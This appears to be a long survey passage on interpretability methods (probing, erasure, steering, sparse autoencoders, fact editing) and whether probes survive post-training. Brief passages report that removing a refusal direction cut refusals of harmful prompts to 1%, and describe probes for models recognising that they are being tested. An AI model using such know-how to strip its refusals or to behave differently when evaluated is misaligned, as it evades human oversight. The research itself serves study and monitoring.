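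The lack of correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing a property is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result. It covers only six properties, and raw accuracy overstates how well the probes decode some of them. A named-entity probe can get 86% by always guessing the most common label. Scoring each probe by its gain over such guessing raises the rank correlation with the damage to about 0.77. The large loss for dependency relations is also hard to interpret, because removing 738 random directions does nearly as much harm. The evidence that the model uses part of speech is much stronger, since erasing the 12 tags caused a loss 28 points larger than random removal did.

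Elazar and colleagues also tested how erasing part-of-speech information affected BERT's predictions of different kinds of masked words. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

Erasing a property at one layer at a time gave results that differed from the usual order of layers, in which part of speech comes first. With visible words, erasing part of speech did the most harm at layer 11, a loss of 41 points, although probes could read the property from every layer. With masked words, layer 3 was among the most important. After an erasure near the top, BERT has few layers left in which it could recover the information, so the size of the loss doesn't by itself show where BERT computes part of speech.

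### From erasing to adding

Erasing a property suits models trained to restore a missing word, because researchers can check whether the model still predicts the correct one. Many questions about chat models concern behaviour with no single correct wording, such as refusing a request. Researchers can test such behaviour by adding a direction to the model's activations, which visibly changes the reply. To find the direction, they need only examples with and without the behaviour.

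An early version for decoders, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), searched for a vector that would make a frozen GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence. Averaging these vectors separately over positive and negative reviews and taking the difference gives a direction for sentiment, as the retrospective *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) explains. Researchers now usually skip the search and subtract average activations directly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of steering by how much the log-odds of the desired answer rise per unit of steering strength.

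Methods should be scored separately on how well they detect a concept in a model's activations and how well they steer the model's output toward it. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ranks methods on each task, and in its tests on Gemma 2, prompting steered the model better than any method that changes activations. Failing to steer a model with a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since a prompt may still bring it out.

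### Accurate probes with weak or reversed effects

Li and Subramani, who could decode inflection from every layer, also tried to change it. They took the average difference between the activations of, for example, "-ed" and "-ing" forms and added it to a word's activation. At moderate strength, this changed the decoded inflection in most models. It worked less well in the middle layers of models such as GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and Pythia, although probes stayed accurate there. In those layers, a few directions account for nearly all the variation between activations, and some values are very large, reaching about 8,000 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

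The result is not yet evidence about use, because Li and Subramani judged success with their own linear probe and not with the model's output. If $W$ holds the probe's weights and $v$ is the added vector, then

$$(h + \lambda v)W = hW + \lambda vW$$

The experiment shifts the probe's scores by the same amount for every word, so it measures how well the average difference aligns with the probe, relative to the spread of the activations. It doesn't involve the model's later layers, so it doesn't show whether the model would write a different form.

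Whether steering affects the output depends on the readout, which is how later computation turns the activation into an answer. In the two-dimensional example, let the readout be $u \cdot h$. If $u = (1, -2)$, then $u \cdot w = 0$ and adding $w$ has no effect, however well $w$ separates singular from plural. If $u = (-1, 1)$, then $u \cdot w = -1$ and adding $w$ lowers the score. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applies this reasoning to real models by treating the rest of the network as roughly linear, much as the logit lens does. Across 24 families of concepts, a measure of how directly the output layer can decode a concept predicted the largest steering effect, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

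In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors that detect a concept but make the model express it less when added. They studied single attention heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using five concepts, including refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking. They computed each vector by subtracting a head's average output on examples without the concept from its average output on examples with it. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one such vector separated wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97, but the model chose wealth-seeking answers less often as they added more of it.

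Torop and colleagues found three inverted vectors for every combination of model and concept. They searched for these deliberately, so the finding doesn't show how common inversion is. In a second test, they steered many heads at once and reversed the sign of any vector that appeared to be inverted, which improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. To detect inversion without generating text, they checked whether steering one head made later heads respond as if the concept were present or absent. This separated inverted from ordinary vectors with 82% accuracy. Inversion may occur because some heads respond to a concept by damping it, but the researchers use their measurement only to detect inversion, not to explain it.

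Good separation still usually suggests that steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 36 behaviour datasets, steering was stronger and more consistent where activations were better separated. The study used vectors from contrastive activation addition, which normally changes a whole layer. A layer combines the output of many heads, so a few inverted heads may matter less.

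### When a label names the wrong thing

Sparse autoencoders offer another source of directions. They are separate networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of thousands. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active, then steer with it once to check the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that one steering strength is not enough. They examined a feature in Qwen3 1.7B with the label "AI self-disclaimer", which is active when the model writes that it has no personal thoughts or emotions. They then asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" at five strengths:

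| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding the feature made disclaimers rarer, which should not have happened if the feature simply caused them. At a steering strength of +500, the model instead began to write like a contemplative philosopher. But only 12 of the 96 replies at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering.

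Gemma 2 2B provides a cleaner example. Subtracting a feature with a similar label reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of replies, and the model referred to itself as "we" in every reply, up from 5.6%. The text was about as varied as normal. The label described when the feature was active, but not all the effects of changing it. It is unclear how often this happens, since a screen of 50 features in Qwen found no other coherent switch.

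A successful intervention also doesn't necessarily show how the model represents a concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B into sparse-autoencoder features. The concept's own feature was among the top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time. Either the vectors work through other features, or the autoencoder does not divide concepts the way its labels suggest.

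### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Facts are a useful second case because researchers have tried both to locate them and to change them. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a mask. They looked at neurons, the individual numbers inside BERT's feed-forward networks, at the masked position. To score a neuron, they raised its value gradually from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and added up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

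$$\text{score} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\gamma$$

About four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers, scored highly across several wordings of the fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing or doubling the most active neurons instead changed the probability by less than 2%.

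Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a different method, causal tracing, on GPT-2 XL. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and stored every activation. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less probable. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run. The effect of that activation is

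$$P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15, in the lower-middle part of the network, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from feed-forward networks and little from attention. Dai and colleagues looked only at the masked position in BERT, so they could not have found a similar site at the subject's last token. The two results therefore don't show that encoders and decoders store facts in different layers.

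Meng and colleagues then changed facts the model had learned by editing one feed-forward matrix in the middle layers. Their method, ROME, finds the vector $k$ that represents the subject and a vector $v$ that leads to the new answer. It then edits the matrix to map $k$ to $v$ while disturbing other outputs as little as possible. In one test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the fact was stored.

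Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter decoder, completed correctly. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits to the layers that editing methods normally change worked even for the many facts that appeared to be stored in other layers.

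ROME succeeded so often that tracing had little variation in success to explain, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods, where success varied more. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation. They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, not which weights can be edited to change the answer. Tracing was still useful for choosing the token position, since ROME works better at the subject's last token than elsewhere.

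In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) question whether such edits change knowledge at all. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar and found one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing neurons shifted probabilities but seldom changed the top answer. ROME's edits also often failed to carry over to equivalent statements. For example, a model edited to name Rome as the capital of Canada should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", and a change to what treats a toothache should apply to "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward networks store patterns of token use rather than knowledge. The failures are good evidence that the edits are shallow, but weaker evidence about the unedited model, which could store a fact and its reverse separately.

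### How interventions can mislead

Erasure and steering can produce activations unlike any that the model computes from real text. The model's response is then weak evidence of its normal behaviour. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered a reasoning model with vectors for 53 mathematical concepts. At a strength of 0.3, 48 moved the model towards their own concept. At 1.3, 94% of the words it wrote were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore". Common checks can miss less obvious damage. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen at +500, a standard detector of loops and very short replies flagged nothing, although the vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal. A steering result is more convincing if it appears at low strengths and grows steadily before the text deteriorates.

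Backup computation causes the opposite error, in which erasing a property has no effect even though the model uses it. After Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Those layers had rebuilt much of the information, perhaps from non-linear traces left by the erasure. One feature can also compensate for the loss of another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features in Qwen, for philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left a soup recipe intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength sometimes filled it with meaningless codes. Across all prompts, this happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they added random vectors that distorted the activations by a similar amount. An erasure with no effect is therefore weak evidence that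 the model doesn't use a property, unless the researcher also checks that later layers have not recovered it.

Small effects can also compound in generated text, so a large change in the full reply may come from a weak effect on each prediction. Researchers often add the vector at every generated token (*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, 2025). A vector that makes each of 100 tokens 5% more probable makes the whole sequence about 130 times more probable. The model also attends to what it has already written, so a few formal words at the start can keep the rest of a reply formal even where the vector has little influence. Measuring the log-odds of the first token avoids this compounding, though it may miss behaviour that appears only later. Switching the vector off after the first sentence would show how much of the change in the rest of the reply comes from the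 text already written.

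## Whether probes still work after post-training

Li and Subramani found the same patterns for inflection and lemmas in base models and their instruction-tuned versions, but they trained new probes for every model. The information therefore survived post-training, though it could have moved to other directions in activation space. If the directions do move, researchers have to train a new probe after each release instead of reusing the base model's probe on the chat models made from it.

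### The transfer test

To find out, a researcher trains a probe on one checkpoint (a saved version of a model), applies it unchanged to activations from another, and compares it with a probe trained on the second checkpoint. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probes trained on checkpoints A and B, and $H_B$ holds test activations from B, the cost of reusing the old probe is

$$\text{transfer loss} = \text{score}(p_B, H_B) - \text{score}(p_A, H_B)$$

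Both probes receive the same activations, so the result does not depend on whether the property is easier to decode in B than in A. The test makes sense because B's training started from A's weights, so the two models' activations have roughly the same coordinates.

A quicker check is the cosine between the two probes' directions, but it can disagree with the transfer test. A probe's score depends only on how far an activation lies along the probe's own direction. Suppose the base probe's direction is (1, 0), and in the chat model the average activations of the two classes differ by (4, 3). The cosine is 0.8, an angle of 37°, yet the old probe still captures 4 of the 5 units that separate the classes. If each class is a round Gaussian cloud and the averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, then

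$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, the old probe scores 0.998 and the best possible probe just over 0.999. If the classes differ by only (1.2, 0.9), the same angle lowers AUROC from 0.86 to 0.80. The cost of a rotation therefore depends on how well separated the classes are.

A probe can also fail when the cosine is 1. If post-training shifts every activation by the same amount along the direction, scores of −2 and 2 might become 4 and 8. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a probe with a threshold of 0 now puts every input in the same class.

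### Large rotations with little loss

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured both quantities for probes that detect harmful requests. Tsatsos used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos trained the probes on 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in killing a Python process and killing a person.

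The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° between the base models and their successors. The base probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, and this changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. They scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than new probes trained on each successor. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. In the reasoning models, 38 directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

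The thresholds were less stable. On a second set of prompts, the base probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these requests, although their AUROC on this set changed by at most 0.042. A text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.64 on the same prompts, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the probes on the base models, so part of what transfers may be a response to alarming words.

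A few dimensions with very large values can dominate this cosine too. For one base model and its reasoning version, the unscaled cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out, so Tsatsos divided each dimension by its standard deviation in the base model. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) similarly reports that closer alignment of activation spaces did not mean better probe transfer between unrelated models.

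### Truthfulness, stored facts and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the transfer test for truthfulness on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave the models short true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and computed a truthfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They used statements on five topics to compute the direction and tested it on a sixth. The table shows accuracy on the chat models, in per cent.

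| Test statements | Llama, own probe | Llama, base probe | Mistral, own probe | Mistral, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 94.65 | 95.91 | 95.90 | 95.82 |
| Spanish words and their meanings | 95.18 | 98.94 | 84.11 | 88.83 |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.73 | 92.18 | 87.93 | 90.23 |
| Classes of animals | 98.75 | 96.46 | 99.09 | 98.93 |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 96.18 | 95.13 | 79.87 | 84.19 |
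| Scientific facts | 82.47 | 80.86 | 76.09 | 76.27 |

The base probe lost at most 2.3 points and did better than the chat model's own probe in 7 of 12 comparisons. It could do better because the probes had to generalise to a new topic, so the score of the chat model's own probe is not an upper limit.

The same probe could also be more accurate after post-training. On city statements, a probe trained on Llama's base model scored 81.06% on that model and 95.91% on the chat model. Post-training may have moved the representations of true and false statements further apart along the probe's direction, or shifted them relative to its threshold.

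The truthfulness direction also transferred as a steering vector. Du and colleagues used it to switch the models' answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE", and measured how much this changed the difference between the two probabilities, as a share of the largest possible change. In Llama's chat model, the base model's direction achieved 66% to 90%, depending on the topic, and the chat model's own direction achieved 62% to 88%.

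To compare where the models carry facts, the researchers used a form of causal tracing. They copied single activations from a true statement into a false one that differed only in its subject, and recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". The resulting maps of influential layers and tokens correlated at 0.98 or higher between base and chat models. The method probably overstates the match somewhat, because it sets all effects in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps. Activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and also develops new ones.

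Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons explain why base and post-trained models differ in confidence. These neurons have large weights in the last feed-forward layer but barely affect which token ranks first, so they mainly make the output distribution sharper or flatter. Base and post-trained models largely shared these neurons, with similar weights, so the neurons do not explain the difference.

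### A direction that does not carry over

Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues computed a direction from harmful and harmless prompts in each model, choosing the layer and token position where it steered best. The base model's direction had a very low cosine with the directions from post-trained models. They then used each direction to steer Llama's chat model:

| Source of the direction | Harmless prompts refused after adding it | Harmful prompts refused after removing it |
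|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 98% |
| Base model | 8% | 95% |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | 98% | 36% |
| Chat model itself | 100% | 1% |

The supervised fine-tuned model comes from a separate project that fine-tuned the same base model on its own data, so it is not an earlier stage of Meta's chat model. Two post-training efforts therefore produced directions that had similar effects when added, though not when removed. The base direction also had some effect, since adding it to the supervised fine-tuned model raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 85%.

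Tsatsos's probes also separated harmful from harmless prompts, and they transferred well. The two results are compatible because recognising a harmful request is different from refusing it. The base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, so the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts may mostly reflect the prompts' topics. The low cosine similarity is harder to interpret because the directions may come from different layers or positions.

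### Stage by stage

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) probed OLMo 3 at successive stages of post-training for whether a prompt looks like a test or like ordinary use. OLMo 3's developers published the base model and versions after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and after further training for reasoning. At each stage, the researchers computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts and tested it on benchmark questions and real user conversations. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.

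Supervised fine-tuning changed the direction much more than later training did. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the three later ones in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the later directions had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. AUROC also rose after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. However, steering had a larger effect on the output after every stage, even though the direction hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning.

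These cosines don't show how well the base probe would have worked on the later models. A 34° rotation is within the range where Tsatsos's probes lost little performance, but a 44° rotation is outside it. The comparison is also rough because Heidari and colleagues computed their directions from unscaled activations. Even good probes poorly predicted what a model would write. Across six models, the rank correlation between the probe's score and how clearly a reply showed awareness of being tested stayed below 0.19.

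### Task vectors from chat models

Directions can also transfer from a chat model back to its base model. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this with function vectors, which represent a task such as naming a country's capital. They ran prompts containing instructions for the task and identified the 20 attention heads whose outputs did most to produce right answers when copied into prompts with uninformative text in place of the instructions. If $\bar a_k^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $k$ on task $t$, the function vector is

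$$v_t = \sum_{k=1}^{20} \bar a_k^{\,t}$$

The researchers added this vector about a third of the way up the network while the model read a question without instructions. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%.

Vectors from post-trained models also worked in three of the base models, bringing accuracy close to that of the post-trained versions. They had little or a slightly harmful effect in the small Llama 3.2 models. The three base models where the vectors worked could already perform the task when given the right vector. Post-training seems mainly to have improved the models' ability to produce that vector from an instruction.

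Results from OLMo 2's training stages support this account. Instruction vectors from the base model were weaker. They improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, but the final stage of reinforcement learning added little. Vectors built from worked examples were effective at every stage. Some of the weakness in base models may come from using a fixed layer, which worked poorly for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

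### Features learned on a base model

A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of directions at once, but training one takes far more data than training a probe. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, replaced activations in a chat model with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measured how well the model still predicted text:

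$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. In Mistral 7B's chat model, an autoencoder trained on the base model recovered 98.85% of the loss, and one trained on the chat model recovered 99.01%. Both scores look good because zeroing the activations raised the loss so much, from 1.70 to 10.37. An autoencoder that added 0.43 to the loss would still have scored 95%.

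Autoencoders trained on the base model did not transfer to the chat model for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in post-training. Transfer also failed on the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely long activation vectors, mostly beginning-of-sequence tokens and newlines. For Mistral, training the base autoencoder on 5 million more tokens fixed this, whereas training a new one took 800 million.

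In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B did almost as well on loss as those trained on the chat version, but fell further behind on the share of variance left unexplained. The researchers suggest that post-training mostly reweights existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, look for such chat-specific features by learning a single set of features for the base and chat models together.

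When autoencoders trained on a base model are applied to its chat version, much of the loss comes from the change in text. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested such autoencoders on six pairs of models. Switching from ordinary text to chats increased unexplained variance by about 5%, even in the base model. Switching to the chat model as well added only 2% to 3%.

A base model's autoencoder can reconstruct chat activations even when many of the active features differ. Galichin and colleagues examined the roughly 13% to 17% of tokens for which base and chat activations differed most. Of the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both, yet the base autoencoder still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well. Some mismatch is likely because the researchers selected the tokens for their differences. They conclude that post-training makes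 existing features respond in new contexts. A label based on a feature's behaviour in the base model may therefore be wrong in the chat model, even when the autoencoder transfers.

Activations can stay similar after further training even when their feature values change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, already a chat model, on separate tasks. After 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the layer 22 activations from before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.960, but their feature values had a cosine similarity of only 0.557. Each feature is active only above a threshold, so a small change in activations can switch it on or off.

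Transfer also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that base autoencoders transferred to the instruction-tuned version of Dream, the text diffusion model, at every depth tested except the deepest. Researchers still reuse base autoencoders. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies one from the GPT-4o base model to post-trained versions. But Google's *Gemma Scope 2* includes separate autoencoders for pretrained and instruction-tuned models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a set for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

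### When to reuse a probe

| Property | Effect of post-training | What to do with the base probe or direction |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of short statements | Almost unchanged | Reuse it for detection and steering. |
| Harmfulness of a request | Ranking almost unchanged | Reuse it, but set a new threshold. |
| Test or ordinary use | Strengthened, mainly by supervised fine-tuning | Test it first. A probe from the supervised fine-tuned model is a safer choice for later stages. |
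| Task given by an instruction | Strengthened by supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Take the vector from the post-trained model. |
| Refusal, when steering | Changed | Compute a new direction. |

The direct probe tests by Tsatsos and by Du and colleagues used plain prompts or statements, not conversations in a chat template. Probes may transfer less well at the position where a chat model forms its answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes for a text's authorship changed little at the text's tokens but transferred only partly at the final position.

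## How post-training changes the use of represented information

Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT for a task mostly changes the upper layers and leaves linguistic information decodable. Minder and colleagues list four later studies of fine-tuning with similar results. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed a comparable idea about chat models, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it which format and style to answer in.

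If both ideas hold, post-training should leave a chat model's representation of a text largely intact and change how the model uses it to produce an answer, mostly in layers near the output. Probes that keep working after post-training support the claim that the representation stays intact, but not the claim about how its use changes.

### Weights and template change together

Researchers usually give a base model plain text and a chat model the same text inside a chat template. Any difference between the models can come from the new weights or the template tokens.

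Maczan (2026) measured both effects in *As a Language Model* by asking eight pairs of models (up to 9 billion parameters) questions about themselves, such as "What does it feel like to be you?" Claude Opus 4.8 checked the replies for disclaimers ("I'm just a language model") and for claims of experience ("I feel").

| | Base model, plain text | Chat model, plain text | Chat model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
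| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

If $Y$ is the rate of some behaviour, the usual comparison splits into an effect of the weights and an effect of the template:

$$Y_{\text{chat, template}} - Y_{\text{base, plain}} = \bigl(Y_{\text{chat, plain}} - Y_{\text{base, plain}}\bigr) + \bigl(Y_{\text{chat, template}} - Y_{\text{chat, plain}}\bigr)$$

Disclaimers rise by 41 points in total, 24 from the weights and 17 from the template. For claims of experience, a rise of 9.5 points from the weights and a fall of 14 from the template combine into a total fall of 4.5. Comparing only the first and last columns would therefore give the wrong direction for the effect of the weights on claims of experience. The split is incomplete because the study did not test base models with a template, which might affect them differently.

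Maczan also computed a disclaimer direction in three of the chat models. Adding it without the template raised the disclaimer rate from 28% to 50%, from 33% to 53% and from 52% to 75%, which is at or above each model's rate with the template. This does not prove that the template works through this direction, since other changes could produce the same rates. In Qwen, adding a random vector of the same length lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that random vectors are not a neutral control. At the strength they used for comparison, random vectors reduced the variety of words in the text by about a third.

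Researchers can avoid confusing the effects of post-training with those of the chat template by giving the base and chat models exactly the same input, so that only the weights differ. Plain text takes the chat model out of its usual setting, while a chat template includes tokens that the base model has had little training on.

### Answers that do not follow the representation

Jochen Laubrock's *Represented but misread*, from November 2026, compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, using identical plain prompts. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock measured each model's log-odds for answering "KI" (AI) over "Mensch" (human) and compared them with linear probes on the activations at the last position of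 the prompt.

The measure of success, $d'$, comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgments:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

This formula gives the distance between two classes, $d'$, from the AUROC. If a random AI text scores higher than a random human text 76% of the time, $d'$ is 1. At 50% it is 0, and at 24% it is −1.

Like AUROC, $d'$ depends only on how the scores rank the texts, so a general preference for one answer does not affect it. A negative $d'$ therefore means that the properties of AI texts push the score towards "human", not that the threshold is badly placed.

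The probes separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. A classifier based on word frequencies did as well or better, scoring 1.73 on the chat messages and an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the other two sets, so the information consists largely of ordinary vocabulary and style. The models made little use of this information in their answers. Post-training lowered the answers' scores in 14 of 18 comparisons, with an average change of −0.34 across the six model families (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). For example, Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on textbook summaries, and Qwen3 8B fell from −0.36 to −1.01 on newspaper segments.

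The average decline persisted when Laubrock reworded the prompt, but the individual results often changed. Across three prompts the mean change was −0.29, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with every prompt. A user would also not notice many of these changes, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95% of the texts. The scores therefore reflect how strongly the model favors an answer more than which answer it gives.

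Scores fell below zero partly because the signs of AI authorship differ between kinds of text. A probe trained on newspaper segments ranked the chat messages in the wrong order, with a $d'$ of about −0.5. Several post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages in this collection were richer in verbs and adverbs. Putting 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt improved most models, but the post-trained ones still did worse than their base models.

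Post-training also made most models respond more strongly to being told what share of texts were AI-written. If a model treats the stated share as a prior probability, raising it from 20% to 80% should move the log-odds that a text is AI-written by $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. Base models moved by 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this difference arises because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in general.

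On a second task, post-training had the opposite effect. Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes reached 4.54, the highest measurable value, in all six base models, and stayed at or near it after post-training. The models' answers scored as follows:

| Model | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
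| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training corrected the answers of four models whose base versions misjudged the statements. The results for the two Gemma models are less certain because their base versions gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only 18% to 32%.

In the base models, probes trained on simple affirmative statements ranked negated statements in the wrong order, with scores of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. The probes apparently detected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not", which suggests what went wrong in these models. After supervised fine-tuning, probes trained the same way scored 0.69 and 3.05. Probes for simple factual statements transfer well between base and chat models, but testing that transfer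 would not reveal this change.

### Early weights and late positions

Because a post-trained model starts from its base model's weights, researchers can combine layers from the two. In model stitching, the first $\ell$ layers come from one checkpoint, A, and the rest from another, B:

$$h_\ell = F^{A}_{1,\ldots,\ell}(x), \qquad \text{output} = F^{B}_{\ell+1,\ldots,L}(h_\ell)$$

In the authorship tests, hybrids of base and fine-tuned models scored closer to the model that supplied their lower layers. If post-training had changed mainly the upper layers, as in BERT, the hybrids should have behaved like the model that supplied those layers. On textbook summaries, the Apertus base model scored 0.43 and the supervised fine-tuned one −0.04. A hybrid with 8 base layers below 24 fine-tuned ones scored 0.59, and one with 8 fine-tuned layers below 24 base ones scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning lowered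 the score from −0.12 to −0.50, and a hybrid with only six fine-tuned layers below the base layers scored −0.48.

Both Apertus hybrids scored outside the range of their two source models, so stitching itself has side effects. On a factual task that fine-tuning had barely changed, the hybrids scored close to their source models, but those scores were far from chance, where small disturbances matter less. On the chat messages, using the base model's early layers undid the effect of fine-tuning, but using the fine-tuned model's early layers did not reproduce it. The change is therefore unlikely to be confined to the upper layers, though these results locate it only roughly.

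Activation patching shows at which tokens the two checkpoints differ. Laubrock gave both the same prompt, with the question after the text, then replaced one checkpoint's activations with the other's at selected positions after a given layer. The table shows the scores for Apertus after layer 16 of 32.

| Activations replaced | Fine-tuned model, with base activations | Base model, with fine-tuned activations |
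|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| Tokens of the text | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Tokens after the text | 0.41 | −0.42 |

Replacing the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue, reversed or reproduced the effect of fine-tuning, while replacing the text tokens had almost no effect. The pattern was the same in OLMo 2.

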